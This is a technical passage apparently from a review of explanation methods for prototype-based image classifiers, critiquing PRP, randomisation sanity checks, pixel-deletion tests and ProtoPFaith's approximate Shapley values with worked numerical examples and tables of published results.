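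They left out Guided Backpropagation because it had failed. But PRP's rule for convolutional layers fails too, according to Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*. The rule turns each layer into a table of shares with no negative entries, and multiplying many such tables together gradually erases the differences between starting points. Take two units that pass relevance down through identical layers. In each layer, the left unit sends 70% to the left and 30% to the right, and the right unit sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The table shows how much relevance is on the left:

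| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the left | All relevance starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |

After a few more layers, the result no longer shows where the relevance started. When Sixt and colleagues used this rule in VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, the two maps were almost identical.

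Two prototypes with the same best-matching cell could therefore get nearly the same PRP map, even if they had learned different things. The effect is weaker in convolutional layers than in this example because relevance can spread only through overlapping filters, so the map should still show roughly where the match was. But Sixt and colleagues measured considerable convergence in ResNet-50 with a composite set of rules like PRP's.

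This weakens Gautam and colleagues' finding that nearly every prototype had learned the yellow square. If PRP maps depend little on the prototype, ten maps that all mark the square are not ten separate pieces of evidence. The maps cannot be wholly insensitive to the prototype, because they did differ somewhat between prototypes, and on one horse photograph the maps for different prototypes highlighted the horse, the rider, the grass and the watermark. Still, the accuracy figures are stronger evidence for the finding than the maps are.

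### Disputes over the randomisation checks

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend LRP, which several of them helped to develop. They found that LRP and Guided Backpropagation were clearly better than gradients at identifying regions whose blurring changed the network's output, although Guided Backpropagation does poorly on the randomisation check. They attribute the discrepancy to the check itself. Pure noise would pass it easily, since two random maps hardly resemble each other, and gradient maps are noisy. The check also randomises layers from the output down, which leaves the early layers intact at first. If those layers barely respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay dark on a faithful map even when the later layers are randomised.

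These arguments show that we should expect some similarity after randomisation and should not use the check to rank methods. They do not explain why maps for a cat and a dog should be nearly identical in a fully trained network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that whether a method passes the check depends on the task. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label.

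*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers an explanation for both sets of results. Rules that filter out negative terms build a map from the weights of the units that the picture activated, and such a map tends to resemble the picture. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer and enough random weights, the map is approximately the picture. This accounts for the recognisable outlines and the weak response to randomisation. They conclude that the maps show the information from the picture that the network used, not how important each pixel was. If they are right, PRP is better suited to showing that a watermark reached the prototype layer than to measuring how much the watermark contributed to the similarity score.

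Sixt and colleagues considered negative relevance essential for avoiding convergence. LRP-γ, a variant of LRP, favours positive contributions but keeps some negative ones. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports its recent use on transformers and the Mamba architecture. PRP could use LRP-γ without changing its rule for the distance layer. The randomisation check is still used on models meant to be interpretable by design. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to one such model, HiT, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

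### A self-explaining model that needs an added explanation

PRP produces explanations after the fact, which ProtoPNet's designers wanted to avoid. Rudin's objection that users cannot tell when such an explanation is wrong should also apply to PRP. PRP also leaves users to choose between methods that give different results, as they do for the merganser's beak.

Gautam and colleagues reply that PRP leaves "the self-explainability intact". The prototypes, scores and weights stay the same. PRP changes only the picture shown with each score, which the model never used to make its decision. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* therefore treats the display as a replaceable component. It uses PRP for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, and tests the maps separately from the models. The test adds noise outside the highlighted box and measures how much the prototype's score and the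 map change.

The reply is right that replacing a crude display with a better one has no drawback in principle. But it also implies that the model explains itself only from the similarity scores onward. An ordinary deep network computes the latent patches from the pixels, and to understand that step, the user depends on the same saliency methods, with the same weaknesses, as the user of any other classifier. The prototype model does make the task smaller, since a map has to account for one similarity score instead of a whole classification, and the user can compare it with a map of the source image.

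Xu-Darme and colleagues recommend these maps but do not think they make the models self-explanatory. Even a perfect map would only show that the model used pixels from the bird, and the match could still depend on features no person would recognise.

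## Deletion tests of the displayed patches

If a map marks the pixels that produced a similarity score, blanking those pixels should lower the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues ran this deletion test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree and presented the results at a CVPR workshop in June 2023. They compared the models' own upsampling displays with maps from SmoothGrad and PRP, which trace the score back through the network.

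### Blacking out the highest-ranked pixels

They trained five models with the original designers' code and default settings:

| Model | Starting network | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | CUB, cropped to the bird | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | CUB, cropped to the bird | 72.5% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars | 71.4% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | CUB, uncropped | 83.1% |
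| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars | 83.2% |

The ResNet-50 for birds was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, and the other networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The ProtoPNet for cars is much less accurate than the one Sacha and colleagues tested.

For one prototype and one photograph, the test goes as follows:

1. Find the cell that matches the prototype best and record its similarity.
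2. Rank all the pixels of the photograph by their value in the map.
3. Paint the top 0.1% black, about 50 pixels, and run the altered photograph through the network.
4. Divide the new similarity at the same cell by the original one.
5. Repeat with 0.2%, 0.3% and so on up to 2%, about 1,000 pixels.

With *s* for the original similarity and *s*(*a*) for the similarity after deleting a share *a* of the pixels, the ratio and its average are

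$$\tau(a)=\frac{s(a)}{s},\qquad \text{AUDC}=\frac{1}{a_{\max}}\int_0^{a_{\max}}\tau(a)\,da$$

AUDC is the area under the deletion curve. A value of 1 means the deletions had no effect, and lower values mean the map highlighted pixels that the score depends on. For example, if the ratio falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.2, the AUDC is 0.6.

The workshop paper prints the ratio inverted, with the original similarity in the numerator. It would then rise above 1 as the match weakened, which contradicts the paper's explanation that a ratio near 0 indicates a faithful map. In their longer preprint, Xu-Darme and colleagues define the ratio as above. The preprint also reports the areas on a scale where 200 means no effect, so its 196 is the same result as the workshop paper's 0.98.

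The test always measures similarity at the cell that matched best in the original photograph, whereas the model would use whichever cell had the highest similarity after each deletion. If a second cell matched almost as well, the score used in the decision could fall much less than the deletion curve.

As a baseline, Xu-Darme and colleagues made maps that give every pixel a random value. They smoothed these maps with the same 5 × 5 filter they used on the SmoothGrad and PRP maps, so the random deletions also tend to fall in small clumps.

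### The original displays against the traced maps

Each pair of numbers below gives the average AUDC for prototypes on their source images, then for matching patches in test photographs. For ProtoPNet, the test patches are the ten in each photograph that best match prototypes of the predicted class. For ProtoTree, they are the patches at branching points where the tree counts the prototype as present.

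| Model | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, birds | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
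| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

The upsampling display did worse than SmoothGrad and PRP in every model, for both prototypes and test patches. PRP did best in every model except the ProtoPNet built on VGG-19.

ProtoTree's own display did little better than chance on birds. Blacking out the pixels it ranks highest lowered the prototypes' similarity by an average of 2%, compared with 1% for random pixels and 22% for pixels that PRP selected. This is strong evidence against the display whether or not PRP is right, because if the prototype's match came from the small region displayed, blacking out the middle of that region should have damaged the match.

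On birds with ResNet-50, deleting the pixels ProtoPNet displayed lowered the prototypes' similarity by an average of 61%, compared with 69% for PRP and 23% for random pixels, so ProtoPNet's display did identify pixels that matter. The results vary widely from patch to patch. For the same model's test patches, the standard deviation is 0.28 for both methods, nearly three times the difference between their averages, so PRP's higher average does not guarantee a better map for any particular photograph.

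### Why the gain is large in one model and modest in the other

Xu-Darme and colleagues attribute ProtoPNet's small gain on birds mainly to cropping. In a cropped photograph, the bird fills more of the picture, so even an imprecise map is less likely to miss the important pixels. The researchers didn't crop the car photographs. On those, with the same kind of starting network, PRP improved on upsampling by 0.15 for prototypes and 0.20 for test patches, about twice the gain on birds. This fits the cropping explanation, but the two models also differ in their subject and in what their networks had learned beforehand, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cropping.

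The steepness of ProtoPNet's similarity formula complicates comparisons here, as it did in the misalignment benchmark. If blacking out some pixels moves a latent patch from a perfect match to distance 0.1, ProtoPNet's score falls from 9.2 to 4.6 when ε is 0.0001, a ratio of 0.50. In ProtoTree's original formula, the similarity falls only from 1 to 0.90. This steepness is probably why even random deletions lowered the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes on cars by an average of 40%, although they never removed more than 2% of the photograph. Differences down a column of the table therefore don't establish that ProtoPNet's display is much more faithful than ProtoTree's. Comparisons along a row are safer because they use one model and one formula.

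The steep formula would also explain why ProtoPNet's prototypes lose more of their score than its test patches do. The latent patch of a source image starts at distance 0, where an increase of 0.01 in squared distance halves the score. If a test patch starts at a squared distance of 0.05, the same increase lowers its score by only 6%.

In ProtoTree the order is reversed, and deletions lower the similarity score more for test patches than for prototypes. This happens even with random deletions, so the cause is probably the similarity formula and not the saliency maps. Xu-Darme and colleagues print the formula with a squared distance, which makes it nearly flat around a perfect match and could produce this pattern. The original formula by Nauta and colleagues uses the plain distance, which probably would not produce it.

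A third reason is that the test stops at 2% deletion. In ProtoTree, the similarity falls steeply only after larger deletions, so the test can't measure the full effect of even a good map.

### Whether the patch lies on the bird

A display that highlights a branch suggests that the model identifies birds by their surroundings. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines that come with CUB to check how often the displayed patches miss the bird. They count a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of its area is on the bird. The table gives the share of irrelevant patches, again for prototypes first and test patches second.

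| Model | Upsampling | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.3% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 0.9% / 6.1% | 1.4% / 8.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes seem to show background in its own display, as do more than half of the patches it matches in test photographs. With PRP, the share of prototypes drops to 0.5%, or one prototype. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the original display creates "a false sense of bias". Gautam and colleagues had found the opposite error, a display that hid a real shortcut. The two findings are compatible, because a map that points to the wrong place can lead to either error.

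The deletion results support half of this conclusion. The background pixels that ProtoTree displays can't account for the matches, because the similarity persists when they are removed. It is less certain that the bird accounts for them, because overlap with the bird is a weak test that a random map would also pass. If a bird covers 15% of a photograph, about 15% of randomly scattered pixels will fall on it, three times the share needed to count as relevant. Xu-Darme and colleagues say they built the random baseline for relevance as well as faithfulness, but they report no overlap figures for it.

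PRP's maps may benefit from the same effect, because their highest values often lie in several small, separate regions, any of which might touch the bird. The upsampling display marks only one compact area. A PRP patch counts as relevant even if only 60 of its 1,004 pixels are on the bird and the rest are on leaves. A map that traced strong edges would also do well, because a bird's outline is often the sharpest edge in the picture.

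The two measures also give opposite rankings of the maps. In the ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, PRP has the lower AUDC, but SmoothGrad's patches miss the bird less often. With VGG-19, both results are reversed. In both models, the map that looks more sensible, because its patches miss the bird less often, is the less faithful one by AUDC.

Some models do use the background, and a faithful map of such a model has to highlight it. A method that always highlighted the bird would hide the problem. A more direct test would use the outlines to black out the whole background and, separately, the whole bird, then compare the effects on the similarity. Xu-Darme and colleagues did not include such a test.

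Even PRP places 10.0% of prototypes off the bird in the ProtoPNet with VGG-19, compared with 1.4% in the one with ResNet-50. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that the network's design or its pretraining may be the cause. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the ResNet-50 was pretrained on wildlife photographs and the VGG-19 on ImageNet.

### What the longer curves imply for a top-2% crop

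Xu-Darme and colleagues tested how many pixels a match depends on by extending the deletions to 10% of the photograph, using PRP on the prototypes' source images. In the ProtoPNets with ResNet-50, the average similarity fell by 80% before 2% of the photograph was deleted. In the ProtoTrees and the ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop required deleting about 7%.

In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the important 7% is about 3,500 pixels. A crop at the 98th percentile, which Xu-Darme and colleagues use, keeps 29% of them. ProtoPNet's original cut at the 95th percentile would keep 71%, and a cut at the 90th would keep them all plus about 1,500 other pixels. A cut that suits one model can therefore leave out most of the important pixels in another, even when the map ranks them correctly.

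Prototypes also differ in ways the averages don't show. In their supplement, Xu-Darme and colleagues report that ProtoTree's similarity ratios all stay close to 1 until the deletions pass 1% of the image. The ratios then shift gradually towards 0 between 1.5% and 4% or 5%, some much earlier than others. The average AUDC of 0.78 for birds fits this pattern, since a ratio of about 1 over the first half of the range implies an average of about 0.56 over the second. So a reader who saw only the top 1% of a PRP map would see pixels whose removal barely affects the match.

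Xu-Darme and colleagues interpret the areas as the sizes of effective receptive fields. They suggest that ProtoTree's fields are larger because all its classes share the same prototypes, which therefore focus less on very small details. The supplement reports no tendency for prototypes deeper in the tree to depend on smaller areas, even though the remaining species there look more alike.

The similarity formula may account for part of the difference. Starting from a perfect match, a latent patch has to move 0.43 from the prototype to lose 80% of its score in ProtoPNet, and 1.6 in ProtoTree. These distances are in different latent spaces, so they are not directly comparable, but an 80% fall clearly doesn't mean the same thing in both models. The formula can't explain the difference between the two kinds of ProtoPNet, which must come from their networks.

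The drop in similarity after a deletion also may not measure how much the deleted pixels contribute to the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues reason that if removing some pixels cuts the similarity to a fifth, those pixels "amount to 80% of the similarity score". That would be true if each pixel contributed separately. But suppose a prototype matches only where a red throat and a black wing bar appear together. Blacking out either one would destroy the match, so each would seem to account for nearly the whole score. A small deletion that breaks a match therefore shows that the match needed those pixels, but not that they would be enough on their own. Carmichael and colleagues' restoration experiment supports this caution, since recovering the full score took nearly all the pixels.

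However, PRP may rank pixels badly, and deleting them in a better order could break the match with fewer deletions. The smallest area whose removal would break the match is therefore at most 7%.

### Black pixels are also a change to the picture

Blacking out pixels removes information, but it also adds hard-edged black shapes, which are very rare in the network's training data. These shapes may be partly responsible for any fall in similarity. Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped their main test at 2% for this reason, and the longer curves are more susceptible to the problem.

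Scattered deletions create far more edge than a compact deletion of similar area. A black square of 32 × 32 pixels has a boundary 128 pixels long. Forty squares of 5 × 5 pixels cover almost the same area, but their boundaries add up to 800 pixels. PRP's maps mark small scattered regions and the upsampling display marks a compact one, so PRP could score better partly because its deletions disrupt the picture more.

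The random maps partly control for this, because they also delete small scattered clumps. In ProtoTree, random deletions lowered the similarity by only 1% to 3% on average, so added edges alone can't explain PRP's much larger effect. For ProtoPNet on cars, however, random deletions lowered the similarity by 40% and PRP's deletions lowered it by 69%, so general damage to the picture may account for a substantial part of PRP's result.

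Painting a patch black can also change the picture too little. Most of a crow is nearly black already, so painting over its plumage barely changes the picture, and a correct map of the crow would look unfaithful. Replacing the pixels with the photograph's average colour, a blurred version or noise would distort the picture in different ways. If several of these replacements gave the same result, that result would be more trustworthy, as it was in Tomczyk and colleagues' audit of transformer models.

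### Treating ProtoPNet's own maps as the truth

Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, made the opposite assumption. They treated ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity maps as the correct answer and graded other saliency methods by how closely their maps matched these. They considered ProtoPNet's maps more faithful because they come from the model itself rather than from an outside method.

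They used images from PatchCamelyon, a collection of 327,680 small microscope images of lymph node tissue. For each of three network designs, they trained an ordinary classifier and a ProtoPNet to detect breast cancer that had spread to this tissue. They then mapped the ordinary classifier's decisions with eight methods and compared each map with the ProtoPNet's maps for four prototypes, on ten measures taken mostly from research on eye movements.

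SmoothGrad and Occlusion agreed best with ProtoPNet overall. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. Agreement was worst for Deconvolution, which runs the network's layers in reverse, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly hidden copies of the image. In DenseNet-121, SmoothGrad's average rank was between 2.2 and 3.1 out of 8, depending on the prototype, and Deconvolution's was 6.2. But for one prototype in ResNet-152, Deconvolution ranked better than SmoothGrad, at 3.6 compared with 5.0.

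Amorim and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad did well because its maps are less fine-grained than those of similar methods, which makes them more like ProtoPNet's maps. Those are smooth because the program enlarges them from a coarse grid. The ranking may therefore favour smooth maps. There is a more basic problem if, as Xu-Darme and colleagues' results suggest, enlarged similarity maps are less faithful than the alternatives. A method that located the important pixels correctly would then score lower wherever the ProtoPNet map was wrong.

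The comparison would be doubtful even with perfect ProtoPNet maps, because the two kinds of map describe different networks. One shows what matters to an ordinary classifier's decision, and the other shows where a separately trained ProtoPNet matched a single prototype. Amorim and colleagues checked that the paired networks make similar predictions, and with DenseNet-121 the two agreed on 97.5% of the images. But both are at least 97.5% accurate on a two-class task, so they would agree on almost 96% of images even if their errors were unrelated. Two networks can also make the same prediction from different pixels.

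The study shows that saliency methods differ and that some resemble ProtoPNet's display more than others. To rank them by faithfulness, researchers would have to alter the pixels and observe how the network that each map describes responds, as in a deletion test.

### PRP as the standard display in a 2025 evaluation

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller adopted PRP for *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), partly because of Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on CUB and three other collections, with four training runs for each model. Because PRP takes a lot of computation, they tested its maps only on CUB, using the five highest-scoring prototypes in each photograph.

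To test the maps, they add random noise (standard deviation 0.05) outside a box drawn around the top 5% of the PRP map. If the box contains all the pixels that matter, the similarity score should hardly change. They also record whether the best match moves to another cell, whether the rest of the similarity map changes and whether the PRP box moves.

PRP's boxes covered most of what PIP-Net's prototypes responded to, but they did worse for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PRP's quality depends strongly on the features a model has learned. PIP-Net's result may have another explanation, though. Its training rewards it for giving the same output for two altered versions of an image, so noise may hardly affect it wherever the noise falls. Schlinge and colleagues' own results give this explanation some support. When they slightly changed the whole photograph by adjusting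 its colours and adding noise, blur and compression, the scores of PIP-Net's leading prototypes changed by an average of 0.5%, compared with 16.9% for ProtoPNet and 49.3% for ProtoPool. Comparing noise outside the box with the same amount of noise inside it would help to separate the effect of an accurate map from that of a robust model.

The weaker results for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool are harder to dismiss. PRP marks scattered regions, so a box around them can cover much of the photograph, leaving fewer pixels outside it to disturb. If the scores still changed, the boxes missed pixels that affected them. The test did not include the upsampling display, which PRP replaced, so we can't tell from it which method was better.

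Schlinge and colleagues also measured where the PRP patches fall. Their "object overlap" is the share of the bird that the patch covers, and a low value is good because it suggests that the prototype represents one part. Xu-Darme and colleagues instead measured the share of the patch that lies on the bird. A 1,000-pixel patch that lies entirely on a 10,000-pixel bird scores 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

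ProtoPool's patches overlapped the background most. Xu-Darme and colleagues had proposed measuring ProtoPool next because its designers intended the scoring formula to keep prototypes local and away from the background. The formula did not have that effect in Schlinge and colleagues' models. They suspect the cause is that species share prototypes, since many species appear against the same kinds of background. ProtoPNet's patches overlapped the background least, and pruning its background prototypes made little further difference.

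These findings apply to the models as Schlinge and colleagues trained them. Their ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were about 5% to 10% less accurate on birds and cars than in the original papers, a gap they attribute mainly to shorter prototype vectors and to training sets with unequal numbers of images per class.

The evaluation also found that a prototype's PRP patches did not consistently fall on the same part of the bird across test photographs. PIP-Net's designers had reported much better agreement, but they examined only the ten training images most similar to each prototype. Schlinge and colleagues included every test photograph in which a prototype was among the top five, and found that PIP-Net's agreement declined considerably once the matches were no longer near-perfect. Showing only a prototype's best examples can therefore make it look more consistent than it is on the photographs the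 model has to classify.

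## Shapley values for a prototype's distance

SmoothGrad and PRP trace a score back to the pixels by rules their designers chose. In *Keep the Faith* (2023), Wolf and colleagues instead start from six axioms, which are properties they think any map of pixel contributions should have. They argue that Shapley values satisfy all six and that ProtoPNet's own display violates several. Their method, ProtoPFaith, uses approximate Shapley values to divide the squared distance between an image and a prototype among the image's pixels.

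Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a game among its players. For an image, the players are the pixels, and the proceeds are the network's output. When a pixel is absent, it takes a fixed baseline value, such as 0. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the calculation as adding the players one at a time in random order. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel is added.

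### Three pixels and one prototype

Take a picture of three pixels, A, B and C, with values 1, 2 and 2. The network computes a single latent number by adding A and B and ignoring C, so the picture yields 3. The prototype is also 3, which makes this its source image, with a squared distance of 0. If absent pixels have the value 0, the blank picture is at a squared distance of 9, A alone is at 4 and B alone is at 1. The table shows how much each pixel changes the squared distance in each of the six possible orders:

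| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | −1 | −8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | −1 | −8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | −1 | −8 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−3** | **−6** | **0** |

The averages are the Shapley values. They are negative because the pixels bring the picture closer to the prototype, and they add up to −9, the complete picture's distance minus the blank one's. The gradient of the squared distance would be 0 for every pixel here, as it is on any source image. Removing one pixel at a time from the complete picture would give 1 for A and 4 for B, which add up to 5 rather than 9.

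For *n* pixels, the general formula is

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big)$$

where *P* is the set of all pixels, *f*(*S*) is the output with only the pixels in *S* present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those pixels come before pixel *i*.

### The axioms and the original display

| Axiom | What it requires of a map | Wolf and colleagues' objection to ProtoPNet |
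|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The values add up to the difference between the output for the picture and for the baseline | The map covers all cells, but the score comes from one |
| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the output gets 0 | Pixels without effect can light up |
| Sensitivity | A pixel that changes the output does not get 0 | The percentile crop discards such pixels |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps | The logarithm comes between the distances and the sum |
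| Symmetry | Two pixels that could swap places without changing the output get equal values | None |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every image get the same map | None |

Wolf and colleagues accept the last step of ProtoPNet's decision, a weighted sum, which satisfies all six axioms. If the distances were summed directly, each prototype's contribution to the class total would be its distance times its weight. But ProtoPNet first uses a logarithm to turn each distance into a similarity score, so the total is not a weighted sum of distances.

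This objection to the logarithm is weaker than the others, because the logarithm prevents only an explanation in terms of the distances themselves. The class total is still a weighted sum of similarity scores, and Shapley values are linear for any function, so a program could compute Shapley values for each logarithmic score and combine the maps using the last layer's weights.

The upsampling display breaks completeness because it shows the similarity at every cell, while the score is only the highest of these values. In the invented 7 × 7 map, for example, the cells add up to 61.8, but the score is 6.0. The display also breaks the dummy axiom, both for this reason and because an enlarged map can highlight pixels that have no effect on the match, as the two-layer counterexample showed.

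The 95th-percentile cut violates sensitivity because it removes 95% of the pixels whether or not they contribute. Any crop has this problem, including a Shapley map cut at the 95th percentile, so a method can't satisfy sensitivity and also show a prototype as a small patch.

### How ProtoPFaith approximates the values

Exact Shapley values require the network's output for every subset of pixels. Three pixels have eight subsets, but a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 2 to the power of 50,176. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, put the practical limit at 20 to 25 players. Their approximation, DASP (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation), replaces the subsets with averages:

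1. Choose how many of the other pixels are present, say *k*.
2. Describe all random selections of *k* pixels by the mean and variance that they produce in each weighted sum of the first layer.
3. Pass these means and variances through the remaining layers, using a formula for each type of layer, to get the expected output.
4. Do this with and without the pixel of interest and take the difference.
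5. Repeat for other values of *k* and average the differences.

In the three-pixel example, A's contribution for *k* = 1 is calculated with either B or C present, chosen at random. The sum is then 2 or 0, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected squared distance is the squared difference between the mean and the prototype, plus the variance, which gives (1 − 3)² + 1 = 5. Adding A raises the mean to 2 and gives (2 − 3)² + 1 = 2, so A contributes −3. For *k* = 0 and *k* = 2, A contributes −5 and −1. The average of the three contributions is −3, which is A's exact Shapley value.

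To use DASP, Wolf and colleagues changed ProtoPNet in two ways. They dropped the logarithm, so the last layer works on squared distances, and they limited every number in a latent patch to between 0 and 1. This limit makes distances comparable between models and let them derive the mean and variance formulas that DASP needs. They also gave each prototype a contribution score, and the scores sum to the logarithm of the class's probability.

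Estimating the Shapley values required 32 network evaluations per input feature, or about 1.6 million for a photograph if each pixel counts as one feature. One image took about 90 minutes on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

### Results on birds, dogs and chest X-rays

Wolf and colleagues tested their maps on the prototypes' source images. They set pixels to 0 one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and at each step subtracted the new squared distance from the original. The Area Over the Perturbation Curve (AOPC) combines these differences. Because a source image's distance to its prototype starts at 0, the AOPC cannot be positive here, and a more negative value means that the deletions moved the image further from the prototype.

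They used 100 randomly chosen prototypes for each bird and dog model and all 14 for each X-ray model, which distinguishes lungs with pneumonia from healthy ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Images | Network | Balanced accuracy | AOPC, original display | AOPC, ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | ResNeXt50 | 72.0% | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs (Stanford Dogs) | ResNeXt50 | 83.4% | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
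| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | small convolutional network | 72.6% | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

ProtoPFaith's values were more than 1,000 times as large in these and five other combinations of network and images. The largest ratio, over two million, came from an X-ray model whose 14 prototypes had collapsed to three distinct ones.

These results are good evidence that ProtoPFaith found pixels whose removal disturbs the match much more, but not that its maps are 1,000 times as faithful. Squaring the distances exaggerates the difference. Near a perfect match, if one map's deletions move the latent patch 32 times as far as another's, its squared distance is about 1,000 times as large. Wolf and colleagues' printed formula also divides by the sum of the numbers of classes, prototypes and steps instead of by the number of terms, so its values are not average distances. This does not affect the ratio between two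 methods tested on the same model.

The test also favours ProtoPFaith because it deletes a pixel by setting it to 0, the value DASP uses for an absent pixel. A different replacement value could change the result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), which Wolf and colleagues cite for the AOPC, reports that gradient times input ranked first when deleted pixels were replaced with the dataset's mean value, while SHAP, a family of Shapley approximations, ranked first when they were replaced with random colours.

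That paper also uses random deletion orders as a baseline. Wolf and colleagues compared ProtoPFaith only with the original display, not with random orders, SmoothGrad or PRP, and made no comparison on test photographs.

Shapley maps have a much smaller advantage in a test of ordinary classifiers. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports the effect of removing 16 × 16 pixel patches from ImageNet photographs in order of importance. In one VGG-16 network, the area under the resulting curve (lower is better) was 8.32 for random order, 7.08 for gradient times input, 5.78 for LRP and 4.91 for Shapley values estimated by sampling. In a newer network, NFNet-F0, LRP did slightly better than Shapley values (3.64 against 3.77).

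### A changed model and an approximate map

ProtoPFaith's maps explain the changed model, not the original ProtoPNet. Without the steep logarithm, the difference between a close match and a nearly perfect one affects the score much less. For example, the woodpecker's head and wing had scores two points apart in the original model, but their squared distances differ by only 0.011. The two models may therefore learn different prototypes.

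The axioms hold for exact Shapley values, which DASP does not guarantee. It assumes that the numbers within a layer vary independently, and that the distances of the 49 cells do too when it finds the nearest one. But neighbouring cells depend on many of the same pixels, so their distances tend to rise and fall together. The error from ignoring this could be large. The expected minimum of 49 distances with the same mean is about 2.2 standard deviations below that mean if they vary independently, but equals the mean if they all move together.

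Ancona and colleagues found that DASP was more accurate than other fast approximations, but their only image test used handwritten digits of 784 pixels and a network with two convolutional layers. Wolf and colleagues applied DASP to photographs with 64 times as many pixels and to much deeper networks, but did not report checking the results against sampled Shapley values. One could partly check a map by comparing the sum of its values with the total that completeness requires. In *SIC*, a follow-up, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that methods that approximate contributions after training introduce errors on images.

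### Which question a Shapley value answers

The choice of baseline can change even exact Shapley values. If absent pixels in the three-pixel example have the value 1 instead of 0, then A is the same whether present or absent, so its Shapley value changes from −3 to 0. B's changes from −6 to −1. In Wolf and colleagues' bird and dog models, 0 stands for an average colour. In their X-ray models, it stands for black. Healthy lungs also look dark because they are full of air, so the X-ray maps may understate what healthy lung tissue contributes.

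*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this dependence on the baseline is not a fault if researchers state which baseline they use, since different baselines suit different questions. But the dependence weakens uniqueness as a reason for using Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the many versions of Shapley values give very different results. One version averages over training examples that agree with the input on the features present, and can assign half the credit to a feature the model never uses. The version with a fixed baseline, which ProtoPFaith approximates, does not have this problem.

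A Shapley value also averages over incomplete pictures, which on average are missing half the other pixels. Suppose the prototype in the example is 2 instead of 3, so the picture is no longer its source image. A now has a value of −1, which suggests that it brings the picture closer to the prototype, but removing A from the complete picture would reduce the squared distance from 1 to 0. If the prototype is 1.5, both A and B get exactly 0, although removing either would reduce the squared distance from 2.25 to 0.25. Shapley values therefore don't satisfy sensitivity as Wolf and colleagues word it, but they do satisfy a weaker version that covers only pictures that differ from the baseline in a single pixel.

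*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies this effect in image classifiers. The researchers added a red marker to all the dog pictures in a training set and to some of the cat pictures, so the marker became a sign of "dog". A distractor like this can lower the score for "cat" in a complete cat picture. They compared Shapley values with the least core, an alternative that limits how far the credit given to any group of features can fall below what the group achieves alone. Shapley values often gave such distractors more credit than the least core did.

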